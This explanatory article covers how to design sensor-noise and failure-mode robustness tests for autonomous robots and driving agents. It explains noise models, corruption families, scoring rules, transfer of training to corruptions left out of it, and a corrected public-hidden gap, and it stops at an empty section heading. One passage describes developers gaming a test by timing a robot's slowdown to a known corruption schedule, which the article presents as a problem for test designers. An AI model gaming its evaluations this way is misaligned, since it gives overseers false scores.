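# What to publish and what to withhold in a simulated sensor-noise and failure-mode test for autonomous agents

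## What is in a sensor-noise and failure-mode test suite?

A robustness test measures how well an autonomous agent, such as a self-driving car or a warehouse robot, does its task when its sensors give it poor information. A camera image turns grainy in dim light, mud on the window of a laser scanner hides part of the road, and a software fault can leave a robot acting on sensor data that is several seconds old. Engineers cannot wait for each of these events to happen, and some would be dangerous to stage. They instead run the agent in simulation or on recorded data, degrade the signals by formula, and compare its performance with its performance on clean signals. The test suite consists of the simulator, tasks, degraded signals, scoring rule and procedure used to produce the robustness score.

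A corruption is any simulated degradation of what the agent senses. Some corruptions come from a noise model, a formula for random error in a sensor that still works. Others imitate a failure mode, a way a sensor can stop working properly. Corruptions that come from the same formula or mechanism form a corruption family, and severity is the setting that controls how strong a corruption is.

Most suites reproduce the symptoms of sensor faults without simulating their physical causes. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort vehicle sensor faults by cause (hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these) and release a public toolkit of 94 routines for camera, lidar and radar. The routines reproduce symptoms by altering the image or scan that reaches the software, so a single routine that produces a black image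 can represent either a hand over the lens or a lighting outage.

A sensor-noise and failure-mode test suite has at least ten parts, and the tester can publish or withhold each one separately. A developer who knows every detail of the suite can prepare for its faults and no others. But if the tester publishes nothing, developers cannot prepare fairly and outsiders cannot check whether the test is sound.

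### The ten parts, on an invented robot

In a hypothetical example, a company builds an indoor delivery robot with four sensors: a camera, a lidar (which measures distances with laser beams), wheel odometry (which estimates position from the wheels' rotation) and a motion sensor that measures acceleration and rotation. A testing body runs the robot in a simulated office building under eight corruption families at five severities each, for a total of 40 fixed conditions.

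| Part | What it settles | In the robot's suite |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor interface | Which signals reach the agent, in what format and how often | Ten images and ten lidar scans a second, plus wheel and motion readings |
| Simulator | The world and the clean signals | A model of an office building |
| Tasks | What the agent has to do | Carry a parcel to a named room within three minutes |
| Corruption families | The kinds of degradation | Eight, among them frozen camera frames |
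| Code | The exact formula as the computer runs it | The function that repeats the last image |
| Range of settings | How weak or strong each family can be | Freezes of 0.5 to 8 seconds |
| Draws and seeds | The specific random values in one run, and the number that reproduces them | Which lidar points vanish in run 212 |
| Schedule | When a corruption starts, how long it lasts, what it coincides with | Start at second ten, never two at once |
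| Scoring rule | How runs turn into a number | Share of deliveries without a collision, averaged over the 40 conditions |
| Pass threshold | The lowest acceptable number | 80% |

Computers make "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number, the seed, so anyone who has the code, the settings and the seed can reproduce a run exactly. Larger suites often use a generator, a program that draws the families, severities, times and combinations afresh for each run. For a software agent that operates a computer, the "sensors" are screenshots and the outputs of the tools it calls.

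### Noise models

The commonest noise model adds a random error to every reading:

$$y_t = x_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $x_t$ is the correct reading at time $t$ and $y_t$ is what the agent receives. The error $\varepsilon_t$ comes from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. About 95% of the errors are smaller than $2\sigma$ in size. In the lidar experiments of *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026), $\sigma$ is 0.05 m, so most distances are right to within 10 cm.

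Photon noise, also called shot noise, works differently because it depends on the brightness of the scene. A camera pixel counts particles of light, which arrive at random moments. If $\lambda$ photons arrive on average during an exposure, the actual count $N$ varies:

$$N \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(\lambda), \qquad y = gN + r$$

The factor $g$ converts the count to a brightness value, and $r$ is read noise, which the electronics add. The Poisson distribution has a spread of $\sqrt{\lambda}$, so a pixel with an expected count of 10,000 photons is off by about 1%, and one with an expected count of 100 is off by about 10%. This is why dark images look grainy. *NavTrust* (2026), a benchmark for indoor navigation, builds its low-light corruption from photon noise, read noise, an error along whole rows of pixels, and the rounding of brightness to discrete levels. A developer would not guess all four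 from the family name "low-light noise" alone.

For many depth sensors the error grows with distance. A stereo depth camera compares two images from lenses a distance $b$ apart and measures by how many pixels $d$ an object shifts between them. The object's distance is $z = fb/d$, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Differentiating with respect to $d$ shows what a small error $\sigma_d$ in the shift does to the distance:

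$$\sigma_z \approx \frac{z^2}{fb}\,\sigma_d$$

A stereo camera's depth error grows with the square of the distance. With a focal length of 600 pixels, lenses 5 cm apart and an error of a tenth of a pixel in the measured shift between the two images, the depth error is about 3 mm at 1 m and about 5 cm at 4 m.

Motion sensors have a further problem, a bias that wanders. For a gyroscope, which measures the rate of rotation $\omega_t$, the usual model is

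$$y_t = \omega_t + b_t + n_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t + \eta_t$$

The term $n_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise at every step. The bias $b_t$ carries over between steps and changes by a small random amount $\eta_t$ each time, so its typical size grows with the square root of the elapsed time. When the robot adds up many readings to find its heading or position, fresh noise partly cancels but bias does not. If an accelerometer reads 0.1 m/s² too high, the robot's estimated position is off by 5 m after ten seconds, since the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$. *NeuRIO* (2026) simulates motion sensors whose fresh noise has a spread of 0.1 m/s² on the accelerometer and 0.01 rad/s on the gyroscope. It also multiplies each axis by a scale factor near 1 whose spread is itself random, so a developer who knows the full published range still doesn't know the value in any one run.

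Wheel odometry drifts in a similar way. In a test of *ERA* (2026), a system that searches homes for objects, the simulator multiplies each travelled distance by $1+\sigma_d z_d$ and adds $\sigma_\theta z_\theta$ to each rotation, where $z_d$ and $z_\theta$ are fresh standard Gaussian draws. With settings of 1% and 0.1° per action, the estimated position is off by 0.10 m on average at the end of an episode. At the highest setting it is off by 0.96 m, and the system still keeps 95% of its clean success rate. *AVALON* (2026), also an indoor navigation system, fared worse with a wandering bias added to its odometry. It completed all five runs without noise, three at a noise strength of 0.02 and one at 0.04. Five runs per setting is weak evidence, and the two systems do different tasks. The difference in units matters more, because any engineer can reproduce *ERA*'s settings, which are in percent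 and degrees, while *AVALON*'s noise strength is a dimensionless parameter that can't be interpreted without the code.

### Failure modes

A blackout replaces the camera image with an all-black frame. A frozen frame repeats the image from the moment the fault began, $t_0$, so $y_t = x_{t_0}$ for every later $t$. Robots respond differently to the two faults, although the camera stops informing the robot in both. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han et al., 2026) tested both on robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn images and a written instruction into movements. One model, π0.5, succeeded in 95.3% of episodes with clean images. When the wrist camera failed at the start of an episode, it succeeded in 21.3% of episodes under blackout and in none under freezing. The arm also knocked other objects out of place in 42.7% of frozen episodes, compared with 5.3%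 of blackout episodes. Under freezing, the model's commands were nearly the same as under clean input for about the first 20 steps, then diverged as the image became outdated.

Timing changed the result as much as the type of fault did. When the wrist image froze only after the gripper had closed on the object, the same model's success rate was 69.3% instead of zero, even though the fault's family and formula were unchanged. For the other camera, which views the whole scene, the later start hardly helped (6.7% instead of 2.7%). Knowing the start time is therefore useful to a developer, though how useful depends on the sensor.

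The equivalent for a sensor that reports single numbers is a stuck value, where $y_t = c$ whatever happens in the world. The constant $c$ can be the last valid reading, zero, or an implausible extreme. A monitor that catches an extreme value may well miss a plausible one.

Delay gives the agent an old reading, $y_t = x_{t-\tau}$. The lidar experiments above delay every scan by 200 milliseconds and give each scan a 30% chance of being replaced by the previous one. *Alpha (2026)*, a fault-injection suite for robot arms whose planner is a language model, shows that the stated delay can differ from the real one. Its formula is $\tau = 0.10 + 1.40\,I$ seconds, which gives 0.56, 1.02 and 1.50 seconds at low, medium and high intensity $I$. But the simulator had only half a second of history stored when the planner requested an image, so all three settings produced a delay of 0.5 seconds, which nobody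 could have found from the list of settings alone.

Lidar has its own failure modes. A common design stacks several lasers that spin together, each tracing a ring around the robot. Point dropping deletes each measured point with some probability $p$, which thins the scan evenly. Beam dropping removes all the points from some lasers. With 16 beams, losing four removes about as many points as $p = 0.25$, but it leaves gaps at fixed heights where a low obstacle can disappear. A restricted field of view deletes every point outside a certain angle, and Possenti and colleagues list wear in the scanning mechanism and misaligned optics among its causes. Lidar can also report objects that aren't there. In the most severe setting of the command-fusion experiments, 40% of scans contain false readings of 10 cm on 12% of the beams in a forward cone, as if a wall had appeared in front of the robot.

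The invented delivery robot faces a selection of these:

| Family | Setting | Five severities |
|---|---|---|
| Low-light camera noise | Photons at a bright pixel | 1,000 / 300 / 100 / 30 / 10 |
| Camera blackout | Duration in seconds | 0.5 / 1 / 2 / 4 / 8 |
| Frozen camera frame | Duration in seconds | 0.5 / 1 / 2 / 4 / 8 |
| Lidar point dropping | Share of points lost | 10 / 20 / 40 / 60 / 80% |
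| Lidar beam dropping | Beams lost out of 16 | 1 / 2 / 4 / 8 / 12 |
| Lidar delay | Milliseconds | 50 / 100 / 200 / 400 / 800 |
| Wheel-odometry drift | Distance error per movement | 1 / 2 / 4 / 8 / 16% |
| Drifting gyroscope bias | Typical bias after one minute, degrees per second | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.5 / 1 / 2 |

### How real suites set the numbers

Testing each corruption family at five severity levels is an old convention. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 corruption types at five levels each to a standard collection of photographs to create ImageNet-C. *Failure or Drift?* (2026) still uses five levels for each of 20 image corruptions to test systems that track a car's position from a single camera. Three other suites from 2026 depart from the convention in different ways.

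*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tests Alpamayo R1, a driving model that outputs both a path and a written reason for it, under eight conditions. Four add Gaussian noise with $\sigma$ of 10, 30, 50 and 70, presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Two multiply the brightness by 0.4 (a tunnel entrance) or 1.6 (sun glare). The last two add fog with a scattering coefficient of 0.3 (visibility of about 500 m) or 0.7 (about 100 m). Each condition affects all cameras at once, on 1,996 recorded driving clips. The model's random choices start from the same seed in the clean and corrupted runs, so any change in its answer comes from the corruption. The schedule is weak because the noise is independent from frame to frame, which real sensor faults often are not, and because the corrupted prediction never steers the car, so errors cannot build on one another.

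MuViS-C, by Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, is about models that estimate a quantity that is hard to measure, such as the temperature of a racing tyre, from other sensors. The suite first rescales every input channel so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation 1. A severity $s$ between 0 and 1 and a fixed scale $k = 3$ then govern all ten failure modes:

| Failure mode | Formula for the corrupted reading | At full severity |
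|---|---|---|
| Bias | $x_t + sk$ | Constant shift of 3 standard deviations |
| Noise | $x_t + \varepsilon_t$, spread $sk$ | Gaussian noise with spread 3 |
| Scaling | $x_t(1+s(k-1))$ | Signal times 3 |
| Time-varying scaling | $x_t(1+s(k-1)\frac{t}{T-1})$ | Factor grows from 1 to 3 |
| Linear drift | $x_t + sk\frac{t}{T-1}$ | Steady climb to a shift of 3 |
| Non-linear drift | $x_t + sk(\frac{t}{T-1})^2$ | Slow start, same end point |
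| Outliers | $x_t + \delta_t$ with probability $0.3s$ | 30% of readings off by up to 3 |
| Soft trimming | Excess beyond $\pm(1-s)k$ shrinks to 40% | Whole signal shrinks to 40% |
| Hard trimming | Cut off at $\pm(1-s)k$ | Flat line at the mean |
| Hard fault | $sk$ | Stuck at 3 |

$T$ is the number of readings in the window that the model receives. The 3 comes from a rule of thumb that values beyond three standard deviations are abnormal. The suite applies 20 severities to one channel at a time, so a dataset with six channels yields 1,200 conditions and one with 22 channels yields 4,400. Because the code is public, a developer can in principle look up every condition, but preparing for 4,400 of them one by one is harder than preparing for the delivery robot's 40.

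*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes SensorFault-Bench, which has eight fault scenarios for models that predict future sensor readings, such as a wind turbine's output. Instead of using fixed steps, it draws a new severity between 0 and 1 for every test window. At severity 1, drift shifts a signal by 0.75 standard deviations, noise has a spread of 1, a spike reaches 7.5, and attenuation shrinks the signal to a quarter of its size. One timing fault stretches part of the record fivefold, and another squeezes it to a tenth of its length. A stuck sensor repeats its last valid reading for almost the whole window, and missing data blanks out half the window in all channels. In most scenarios, the number of affected channels also rises with severity, up to half of those eligible.

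"Noise at severity 1" is three times as strong in MuViS-C as in SensorFault-Bench, and "stuck" means an abnormal constant in MuViS-C but a plausible old reading in SensorFault-Bench. A developer can therefore learn what to worry about from the family names and severity scale without learning the test itself. Windmann and colleagues say their end points are standardized choices for comparison and make no claim about how often such faults occur in the field.

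The weaknesses a test reveals depend on how it is scored. In *Lost in Fog*, the model's average path error rises only from 2.00 m on clean images to 2.30 m under the heaviest noise. But that noise moved the path by more than 5 m in 70.6% of clips, compared with 18.8% under the mildest noise. Scoring only the average error would make the problem look small.

Brandt and colleagues guard against this with three measures: the average error over all conditions, that average divided by the clean error, and the lowest severity at which any single fault makes the model no better than a constant guess. On tyre temperature, XGBoost, a decision-tree model, has an average error only 19% above its clean error, but a fault in one channel makes it no better than a constant guess even at the lowest severity, 0.05. SensorFault-Bench divides the squared error under each scenario by the clean squared error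 and reports the worst of the eight ratios, so good results in other scenarios cannot offset a collapse in one.

The delivery robot's rule is lenient by comparison. It averages scores over 40 conditions and sets the threshold at 80%, so a robot can fail every delivery in eight conditions and still pass if it is perfect in the rest. Those eight could include all five blackouts. A developer who knows the scoring rule and the threshold can work out which families to neglect.

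### Gaming and preparation

Gaming the test means raising the score without improving the robustness the score is meant to measure. If the delivery robot's developers learn that every corruption starts ten seconds into a run, they could program the robot to slow down at nine seconds and creep until the corruption ends. The score would go up, but the robot would be no safer in a real corridor, where cameras can fail at any time.

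Developers should train robots on noisy images and broken scans, and a test should not penalize them for it. A robot that has learned to recognize a black image and stop will also stop when someone hangs a coat over its camera. Publishing the test conditions harms the test only when the improvement doesn't carry over to other faults the robot could meet at work, including the listed faults at other severities and start times. An honest team that trains on exactly the 40 listed conditions will still have an inflated score if its robot copes only with those.

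Two of the suites above include this distinction in their rules. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions and ask researchers who do so to disclose it, but they allow training on other distortions. Windmann and colleagues supply seven additional fault families for training only, related to but separate from the eight scored scenarios. A developer can train on faults in general, and the score reflects whether that training transfers to the test faults.

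The same idea gives a way to measure the harm. Suppose that before any special training, the delivery robot scores 60% on the 40 published conditions and 57% on a hidden set that its developers have never seen. The hidden set is therefore 3 points harder. After training, the robot scores 85% on the published conditions. If it scores 80% on the hidden ones, the public-hidden gap is 5 points, or 2 after subtracting the difference in difficulty, and nearly all of the improvement is real. If it scores 58%, the corrected gap is 24 points, and the robot has barely improved on conditions outside the published set.

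## What does a developer gain from knowing the corruptions in advance?

A developer who knows which corruptions a test contains can add them to the agent's training data, a practice called data augmentation. The agent's score on those corruptions then usually rises, often by a lot. Whether the agent also copes better with other corruptions depends on how much they resemble the ones in training, and partly on the design of its neural network. Researchers first measured this on image classifiers between 2018 and 2021. Experiments on robots and driving agents are newer and fewer.

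### Leaving one corruption out

One way to measure the value of advance knowledge is to train a network on every corruption except one and test it on the missing one. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, ran this test with 31 corruptions of small images of handwritten digits. Their network read clean digits with 99.2% accuracy and corrupted ones with 90.4% on average. Further training on all 31 corruptions raised the average for corrupted digits to 98.0%, which removed 79% of the errors. When they left out each corruption in turn and trained on the other 30, accuracy on the omitted one averaged only 91.7%, which removed 14% of the errors.

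The averages cover very different cases, as a selection of their results shows (accuracy in percent):

| Tested corruption | No corrupted training images | Trained on the other 30 | Trained on all 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 91.7 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Shifted digit | 56.3 | 87.4 | 96.9 |
| Outlines only | 67.2 | 74.0 | 95.7 |
| Rescaled digit | 96.0 | 85.4 | 97.5 |
| Inverted stripe | 91.5 | 75.4 | 98.2 |

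Knowing about fog in advance did not help, because the network had already learned to handle it by training on the other 30 corruptions. Most of the gain on shifted digits also came from training on other corruptions, presumably because rotation and shear move the ink around too. But training on everything except the inverted stripe lowered the network's score on the stripe by 16 points, and only training on the stripe itself helped. If a tester published 30 of these corruptions and withheld the stripe, the test would expose a weakness that the public list could not, whereas withholding fog instead would have no benefit.

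Training a network on one corruption may not help it with another, even if the two look alike to a person. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) used two kinds of pixel noise: uniform noise, which changes each pixel by a random amount within fixed limits, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on one of them scored close to chance on the other. They then trained networks on eight distortions at once, leaving out one of the two noises, and accuracy on the missing noise was 11 to 14%. Guessing among the 16 object categories gives about 6%, and a network trained on the missing noise scores above 70%.

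During training, Geirhos and colleagues drew the strength of each distortion from the levels they used in the test, so the networks had the equivalent of a fully published corruption family, with code and settings. These specialized networks beat human observers on the distortion they had trained on. People did better than standard networks on most distortions that were new to both, so broad robustness is possible in principle. The near-chance scores came from networks trained from scratch on a fairly small set of photographs. Robots now often start from models already trained on huge image collections, and the same experiment might well give milder results with those models.

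### Corruptions that resemble one another

A developer can benefit from training on a corruption that only resembles the one in the test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained several classifiers on small photographs without motion blur, then tested them on photographs with it. Classifiers trained on overlaid, slightly displaced copies of each image did much better than one trained on clean images, because overlaid copies look blurred. Training with color changes gave no improvement.

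To measure resemblance, they describe an image transformation $t$ by the average change it makes to the internal features $\hat f$ of a network:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\right]$$

The distance from a training method to a test corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average feature change to the closest transformation among a large sample $A$ of those the method produces:

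$$d = \min_{a \in A} \left\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \right\|$$

The formula uses the closest training transformation instead of the average one because a model can learn to handle a corruption from rare examples. In one experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright pixels) and gradually reduced the noise's share. Errors on impulse noise stayed low until the share was almost zero. A developer who can only guess at the contents of a hidden set can therefore mix many guesses into the training data and lose little of the benefit of each.

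Across 512 training methods, a smaller distance on the similarity measure was associated with fewer errors. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, though poor for brightness changes. The measure is useful to a tester, but it can miss a relationship or show one that does not matter.

The same researchers then built a hidden-style test for ImageNet-C, the public suite of 15 image corruptions. They wrote 30 new corruptions, kept the 10 that differed most from the public ones, and set the severities so that an ordinarily trained network found both sets about equally hard (58.1% errors on the public corruptions, 57.7% on the new ones). Compared with that network, four well-known training methods reduced errors as follows:

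| Training method | What it adds to training | Points gained on ImageNet-C | Points gained on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | Learned combinations of standard image edits | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | Gaussian noise in square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | Blends of several image edits | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | The same blends, plus distortions made inside a network | 17.1 | 9.4 |

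Patch Gaussian adds a noise that is itself on the ImageNet-C list, and only an eighth of its improvement carried over to the new corruptions. The other three methods kept between 55% and 65% of theirs, though the comparison for DeepAugment is less exact because its network came ready-made with different training settings. Leaving out two of the ten new corruptions nearly eliminated the gains from Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment, which then had error rates of 57.2% and 57.3%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. Swapping two families in a small hidden set can therefore change the result.

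*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) offers a more direct way to compare two corruptions, $c_1$ and $c_2$. It takes three identical networks and trains one on clean images, one on images with $c_1$ and one on images with $c_2$. A network's robustness to a corruption is $R = A_c/A_{\text{clean}}$, its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. The overlapping score is

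$$O = \max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R^{(1)}_{c_2}-R^{(0)}_{c_2}}{R^{(2)}_{c_2}-R^{(0)}_{c_2}} + \frac{R^{(2)}_{c_1}-R^{(0)}_{c_1}}{R^{(1)}_{c_1}-R^{(0)}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

where the superscripts 0, 1 and 2 stand for the networks trained on clean images, on $c_1$ and on $c_2$. Each fraction is the share of the improvement from direct training that a network gets by training on the other corruption instead. A score of 1 means that training on either corruption is as good as training on both, and 0 means that neither helps with the other.

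In ImageNet-C, the three noises overlap strongly, and corruptions that damage fine texture (noise, blur, pixelation and compression) also overlap with one another. Two corruptions outside the suite, a uniform border around the image and a uniform square that hides part of it, overlapped with none of its 15. Three of four networks known for their robustness on ImageNet-C did worse than an ordinary network on both. With DeepAugment, for example, the error measure fell from 81 to 59 for noises, blurs and pixelation, but rose from 63 to 72 for the hidden square, which is much closer to what a robot with mud on its lens faces.

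Computing the scores for all 15 corruptions took 30 trained networks and two weeks on one graphics processor. Training a robot's control system generally takes more computation than training a small classifier, but the delivery robot's eight families would need only nine training runs, one for each family and one on clean signals.

### Robots and driving agents

In *RobustNav*, Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) studied the same question in agents that navigate simulated indoor spaces. Data augmentation and self-supervised adaptation, which adjusts the agent's vision without human labels, each recovered some of the performance lost to camera corruptions, but with either method the agents still performed far worse than on clean images.

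An experiment with a four-legged robot comes closer to the question of disclosure. Kirdwichai, Driskell-Poole and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, trained a simulated robot to cross ramps, gaps, hurdles and steps using a depth camera. They trained a standard vision network separately on each of four corruption families, with the same settings and frequencies as in the test, and then tested every version on all four families. "Flying pixels" have random false depths, and the vine is a strip that hides part of the view in some frames. The success rates at the highest severity, in percent, were:

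| Trained on | Flying pixels | Gaussian noise | Missing patches | Vine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean depth only | 9.3 | 37.3 | 4.4 | 38.1 |
| Flying pixels | **87.0** | 84.0 | 13.4 | 46.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 66.3 | **86.3** | 17.3 | 41.4 |
| Missing patches | 35.6 | 72.1 | **69.2** | 41.3 |
| Vine | 1.9 | 25.3 | 3.5 | **83.0** |

The bold figures, which average 81%, are for corruptions the robot had trained on. The robot averaged 37% on corruptions missing from its training, and 22% when it had trained only on clean depth. Training on a corruption therefore added 59 points on average, and about a quarter of that gain carried over to the other families.

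Training on one corruption helped mostly with related ones. Flying pixels and Gaussian noise both disturb depth values all over the image, and training on one helped greatly with the other. Training on vines added 45 points on vines, but it did nothing for missing patches and made the robot worse on both kinds of noise.

The overlapping score can also be computed from these results, with success rates in place of accuracy. It is 0.83 for flying pixels and Gaussian noise, and 0.02 for flying pixels and vines. For Gaussian noise and missing patches it is 0.54, the average of two very different fractions. Training on missing patches gives 90% of the benefit of direct training when the test is Gaussian noise, but training on Gaussian noise gives only 17% when the test is missing patches. A tester who has to publish one and hide the other should therefore publish Gaussian noise, because developers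 who trained on published missing patches would get most of the benefit of training on the hidden noise.

Kirdwichai and colleagues also designed a vision network that ignores parts of the image that disagree with the rest. After training on clean depth alone, it succeeded in 91.2% of trials with flying pixels and 93.0% with Gaussian noise, more than the standard network achieved even after training on those corruptions. It reached 65.7% with vines and 47.6% with missing patches. This general gain required no knowledge of the test. Adding vine training raised the new network's success with vines to 96.2% without reducing it in other conditions, so the harm vine training did to the standard network is avoidable. Training on missing patches still lowered the new network's success with flying pixels from 91.2% to 75.3%.

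*NavTrust*, the indoor navigation benchmark, compares four remedies for corrupted inputs. One cleans up the written instructions and has no bearing on sensors. The other three are data augmentation, small corrective modules called adapters, and distillation, in which a network already trained on corrupted inputs guides another. The table gives the share of the clean success rate that one navigation system, ETPNav, kept under corruption:

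| Remedy | Camera corruptions | Depth corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, new corruption in each frame | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Augmentation, one corruption per episode | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| The same, with more practice on weak spots | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| One corruption per episode, at higher intensity | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Distillation | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adapters | 0.33 | 0.89 |

The depth figure was 0.62 without any remedy. All three sensor remedies train on the benchmark's own corruptions, and the results cover only corruptions included in training. They therefore show what a developer can achieve with a published list, but not whether the improvement extends to other corruptions. A small trial on a real robot has the same limit. Augmentation cut the number of steps to the goal from 50 to 42 in noisy low light and from 52 to 46 under blackouts, but both corruptions were on the training list.

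Still, knowing the exact severity helped little here, since training at intensities of 0.8 and 0.9 worked slightly better than training at 0.6, the benchmark's default for this dataset. A developer with access to the scores could choose the training mix from earlier test results, but doing so added only 0.01. Training on a corruption also didn't guarantee success. With missing depth data, ETPNav succeeded in 25% of episodes after training with one corruption per episode and in 66% after distillation, though both forms of training included that fault.

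*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) includes corruptions that were new to the agent. It compares two agents in a driving simulator. One had trained on the same Gaussian noise that the test used. The other had not, but it measured how far each sensor's signal departed from the prediction of its world model (a network that predicts what the sensors will report next) and ignored the sensors that departed most. The two did about equally well under Gaussian noise, but the second did better under glare and jitter (random changes in brightness and contrast).

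A side experiment gives numbers. Zollicoffer and colleagues compared two ways of deciding which camera frames to reject: a detector trained to recognize Gaussian noise, and the surprise measure. With 75% of frames corrupted, the average driving scores were:

| Rejection method | Gaussian noise | Hidden regions | Color fringes | Jitter | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on Gaussian noise | 572 | 484 | −188 | −466 | −578 |
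| Surprise measure | 242 | 276 | 106 | 72 | 100 |

The trained detector clearly won on the noise it was trained on but failed badly on three of the other four corruptions. It did well on the fourth, hidden regions, but scores varied so much between runs that the size of its advantage there is uncertain. Surprise gave weaker but more general protection. A public test of Gaussian noise alone would have made the detector look more than twice as good.

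No study of embodied agents appears to have given one group of developers the full list of corruptions and another only a general description, then tested both groups' agents on the same conditions. The experiments above use a fixed training recipe in place of developers, so the real advantage of having the list could be smaller or larger than they suggest. It could be smaller because developers without the list would train on corruptions they guessed, rather than on clean data alone, and a lucky guess, though rare, may be enough. It could be larger because developers with the list could also exploit the schedule and the scoring rule, which these recipes hardly do. The evidence therefore mainly concerns the effect of publishing corruption families, code and settings, and hardly covers the effect of publishing the schedule, the scoring rule or the pass threshold.

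### Measuring the public-hidden gap

Researchers often report a raw difference between two scores, without correcting for difficulty as the public-hidden gap does. *SciHorizon-eLab (2026)*, a benchmark for laboratory robots, subtracts the success rate with a new object from the rate with a familiar one, for instance when a robot that learned to lift a beaker has to lift a flask. In *SEAR (2026)*, a robot-control program scored 94.4% on the simulated tasks it had practiced and 66.0% when hardware faults were added.

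A flask may simply be harder to grip than a beaker, and hardware faults make a task harder for any robot. To derive the correction, suppose that an agent's score is its general robustness $r$ minus the difficulty $d$ of the set, plus a bonus $e$ on the public set because its developers knew that set:

$$S_A(\text{public}) = r_A - d_{\text{public}} + e_A, \qquad S_A(\text{hidden}) = r_A - d_{\text{hidden}}$$

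The raw difference is $e_A + (d_{\text{hidden}} - d_{\text{public}})$, which mixes exposure with difficulty. A reference agent that has trained on neither set has no bonus, so its own raw difference is just $d_{\text{hidden}} - d_{\text{public}}$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the bonus:

$$G = \left[S_A(\text{public}) - S_A(\text{hidden})\right] - \left[S_0(\text{public}) - S_0(\text{hidden})\right] = e_A$$

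Suppose the delivery robot scores 82% on the public set and 61% on the hidden one, and a reference robot scores 58% and 50%:

| | Public set | Hidden set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | 82% | 61% | 21 points |
| Reference robot | 58% | 50% | 8 points |
| Public-hidden gap | | | 13 points |

The reference robot, which was exposed to neither set, scores 8 points lower on the hidden set than on the public one, so only 13 points of the delivery robot's 21-point drop come from exposure. The delivery robot leads the reference by 24 points on the public set and by 11 on the hidden one. If the reference is an earlier version of the same robot, these leads are the gains from its training, and 11 of the 24 points carried over to the hidden set.

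The correction can reverse a ranking. If we treat the family the legged robot trained on as public and the other three as hidden, the raw gap is 39 points after flying-pixel training and 45 after Gaussian training, which makes the Gaussian version look narrower. After the correction, the gaps are 56 and 25 points, because flying pixels were much harder than the average of the other three families for the robot trained on clean depth, and Gaussian noise was much easier.

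The formula's most doubtful assumption is that the difference in difficulty between the two sets is the same for both agents. The image-recognition data of Mintun and colleagues can be used to check this. Patch Gaussian's corrected gap is 7.7 points when the reference is the ordinarily trained network. Mintun and colleagues also tested five other networks whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation. The gap would be 6.2 points with one of these as the reference and 10.7 with another. It is real in either case, but a tester who found a gap of 2 or 3 points with a single reference could not conclude much from it. Using several references with sensors and designs similar to the tested agent's would show how much the gap depends on the choice of reference.

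The formula also requires that the agent has been exposed only to the public set, and the reference to neither set. If the reference has trained on something resembling the public set, it gets a bonus too, and subtracting that bonus makes the gap too small. If the hidden set has leaked to the developers, the agent gets a bonus on both sets, and the gap shrinks even though the agent is no more robust.

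The calculation also assumes that a percentage point means the same everywhere on the scale. An excellent robot might score 97% on the public set and 95% on the hidden one. Subtracting the reference's difference of 8 points from the robot's 2 would give a gap of −6, simply because there is little room left below 100%. Comparing odds (such as 97 successes to 3 failures) instead of percentages makes the gap slightly positive. When scores are near 0 or 100%, a tester should calculate the gap both ways.

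Chance adds a good deal of uncertainty, because the gap combines four measured scores. With 200 independent runs behind each score in the example, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82\cdot0.18 + 0.61\cdot0.39 + 0.58\cdot0.42 + 0.50\cdot0.50}{200}} \approx 0.066$$

or 6.6 points. The 95% interval for the 13-point gap then runs from about 0 to 26 points. With 1,000 runs per score, it runs from about 7 to 19.

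Even a precise gap does not show how robust an agent is. Patch Gaussian and the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix have the same corrected gap, 7.7 points. But on the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian improved on ordinary training by 1.1 points and the combination by 9.4. A tester who publishes the gap should publish the hidden score beside it.

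## How have robot and game-agent evaluations split public from hidden parts?

Organizers have made very different choices about what to tell developers, without a measurement of how much disclosure weakens a test. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, kept secret what would change in one of its tests and when. The RoboDrive Challenge named its corruptions and forbade teams to train on them. Its successor, RoboSense, reserved hidden test sets for the second of its two phases. The CARLA leaderboard, which ranks driving agents in simulation, hides its routes but publishes its scoring formula, which teams learned to exploit.

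### Hidden changes at a hidden moment

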